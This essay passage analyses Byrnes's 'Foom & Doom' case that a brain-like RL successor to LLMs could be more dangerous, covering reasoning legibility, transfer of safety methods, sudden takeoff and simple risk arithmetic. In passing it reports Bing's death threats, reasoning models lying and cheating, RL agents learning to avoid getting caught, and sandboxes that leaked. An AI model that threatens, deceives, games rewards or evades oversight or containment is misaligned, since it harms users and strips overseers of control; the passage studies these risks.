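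Language models pick up bad traits as well as good ones from human writing, which includes lies, threats and stories about murderous robots. Byrnes mentions the death threats that Microsoft's Bing chatbot made. A successor to language models might also keep more of these human traits than he expects, because projects such as AlphaProof have already built on language models.

LLMs may lose these habits too. Byrnes thinks RL with automatic checks selects for success by any means, and he points to users' reports that reasoning models lie and cheat more than earlier models. If LLMs ever reach AGI, he expects them to get there through much more RL and continual learning, which would remove what makes them fairly safe now. In the simple model, $r_1$ would then rise towards $r_2$, and it would matter less which technology reached AGI first.

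A successor's reasoning may also be harder to read. Developers can look for signs of a bad plan in a reasoning model's written steps, but LeCun's planner would compare lists of numbers, and Silver and Sutton's agents needn't reason in human language. Losing the written steps could be serious, though they needn't accurately describe how the network reached its answer. RL can also make them less legible, as when DeepSeek's R1-Zero began mixing languages. LeCun's design has one advantage, which is that it scores each plan it considers with an explicit objective function, and engineers could record which terms made it choose one plan over another.

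### How much safety work would carry over?

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, commenting on *Foom & Doom 2*, agreed that a MuZero-like successor could be very different from an LLM. But he thought that training on human feedback, interpretability (the study of what happens inside a network) and control (limits on what an untrusted AI can do) would all transfer easily to it.

Byrnes disagrees about human feedback. He says that in an LLM it only makes good habits more common and bad ones less common, and developers often add a penalty that keeps the network close to its pretrained state. A successor that starts from nothing has no habits to choose between, so RL has to create all of its behaviour. If that RL is powerful and its reward is a network's prediction of what people like, the agent may learn to avoid getting caught instead of avoiding bad behaviour.

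Greenblatt's case is stronger for the other two methods, interpretability and isolation. Researchers could use many of the same interpretability tools on any neural network, although they would have to work out again what the network's parts do. Isolation depends even less on the algorithm. A sandbox that reliably contains an LLM agent should also contain a different kind of agent of similar ability, and the lessons from the sandboxes that leaked in 2026 would still apply.

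Continual learning could make an AI harder to oversee even if the successor is only an improved LLM. Suppose an AI has spent six months developing a strategy for a start-up. Byrnes argues that a weaker AI can't check one of the stronger AI's decisions in isolation, because the decision depends on everything the stronger AI has learned about the company. Testing the system before release doesn't solve this, because it will have changed by the time it makes the decision. Developers could save and test a copy every week. This would take extra work and catch some changes, but the weaker AI would still lack the six months of experience.

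### A cheap and sudden successor

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes guesses that once somebody finds the right algorithm, training a human-level system from scratch will require about one gaming graphics card. His most alarming forecast is that AI would then go from seeming irrelevant to AGI to being far more intelligent than people in zero to two years, with no more than about 30 person-years of work. He says the AI 2027 scenario assumes millions of person-years for the same step.

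If he is right, a delay would give very little warning. Tens of thousands of groups around the world could train such a system, so watching the large data centres would hardly help. Safety researchers would have to finish their work while the new method still looked like a toy, because it might become dangerous before anyone sold a product based on it.

Byrnes's main evidence is the human brain. Its design fits into a small genome, yet it uses one general learning method for very different subjects and invented science without a teacher. He also points out that AlphaZero needed a lot of work to reach the level of a good human player but very little more to go far beyond it. Oak Lab has a related plan to build a 20-watt agent.

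These analogies can be doubted. AlphaZero could play millions of games against itself because chess has exact rules, whereas an agent that learns from the real world has to wait for the results of its actions. The brain also took a very long time to evolve, and even a simple design may be extremely hard to find. If a much better method were within reach, someone would probably have found it by now, given the money on offer. Byrnes concedes that such sudden breakthroughs are rare for very profitable technologies, but gives wheels on suitcases as an example of a simple idea that came surprisingly late.

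Greenblatt thinks a MuZero-like system good enough to be AGI would follow one that wasn't quite good enough, and that developers would probably build LLMs into both. The proposed successors have fit this pattern so far, since Dreamer 4 and Meta's robot arm worked but were still weak. However, these results hardly count against Byrnes, because he predicts that the new method will look unimpressive until shortly before it takes off. For the same reason, his forecast is difficult to test in time to act on it.

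### LLMs as a tool for finding their successor

Even if LLMs never become AGI, they could help people build it. Genewein and colleagues write that progress on one path to more powerful AI may speed up progress on the others. An LLM that writes code and runs experiments can also do so for a researcher working on world models or reinforcement learning.

The effect on risk depends on whether LLMs help safety research equally. Suppose a successor is $T$ years away at today's pace, and LLMs multiply the speed of the search for it by $u$ and the speed of safety research by $v$. By the time it arrives, safety researchers will have done

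$$T\,\frac{v}{u}$$

years' worth of work at today's pace. If the successor is 20 years away and LLMs double the speed of both, it arrives in 10 years and the full 20 years' worth of safety work is ready. If they double only the speed of the search, half as much is ready. The second case is a real danger, because LLMs have improved fastest where a program can check the answer. A new learning algorithm either gets a better score or doesn't, while a plausible but mistaken safety proposal may convince everyone who reads it. Governments would also have only 10 years to prepare in either case.

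Byrnes doubts that the speed-up will be large. He expects LLMs to remain research tools in the same class as programming libraries and search engines. If he is wrong and they do become AGI, he thinks they will go on to invent the more dangerous successor themselves. People would then face one risk after the other. With the invented figures of 10% for an LLM-based AGI and 20% for the successor, the risk after LLMs succeed would be

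$$0.10 + 0.90\times0.20 = 28\%,$$

compared with 20% if LLMs fail and people build the successor without them. On these numbers the failure of LLMs would be good news, even though the successor is the more dangerous of the two. But an AGI that people could trust might also be much better than they are at making its successor safe. If its help cut the successor's risk from 20% to 5%, the combined risk would be 14.5%, and it would be better for LLMs to succeed.
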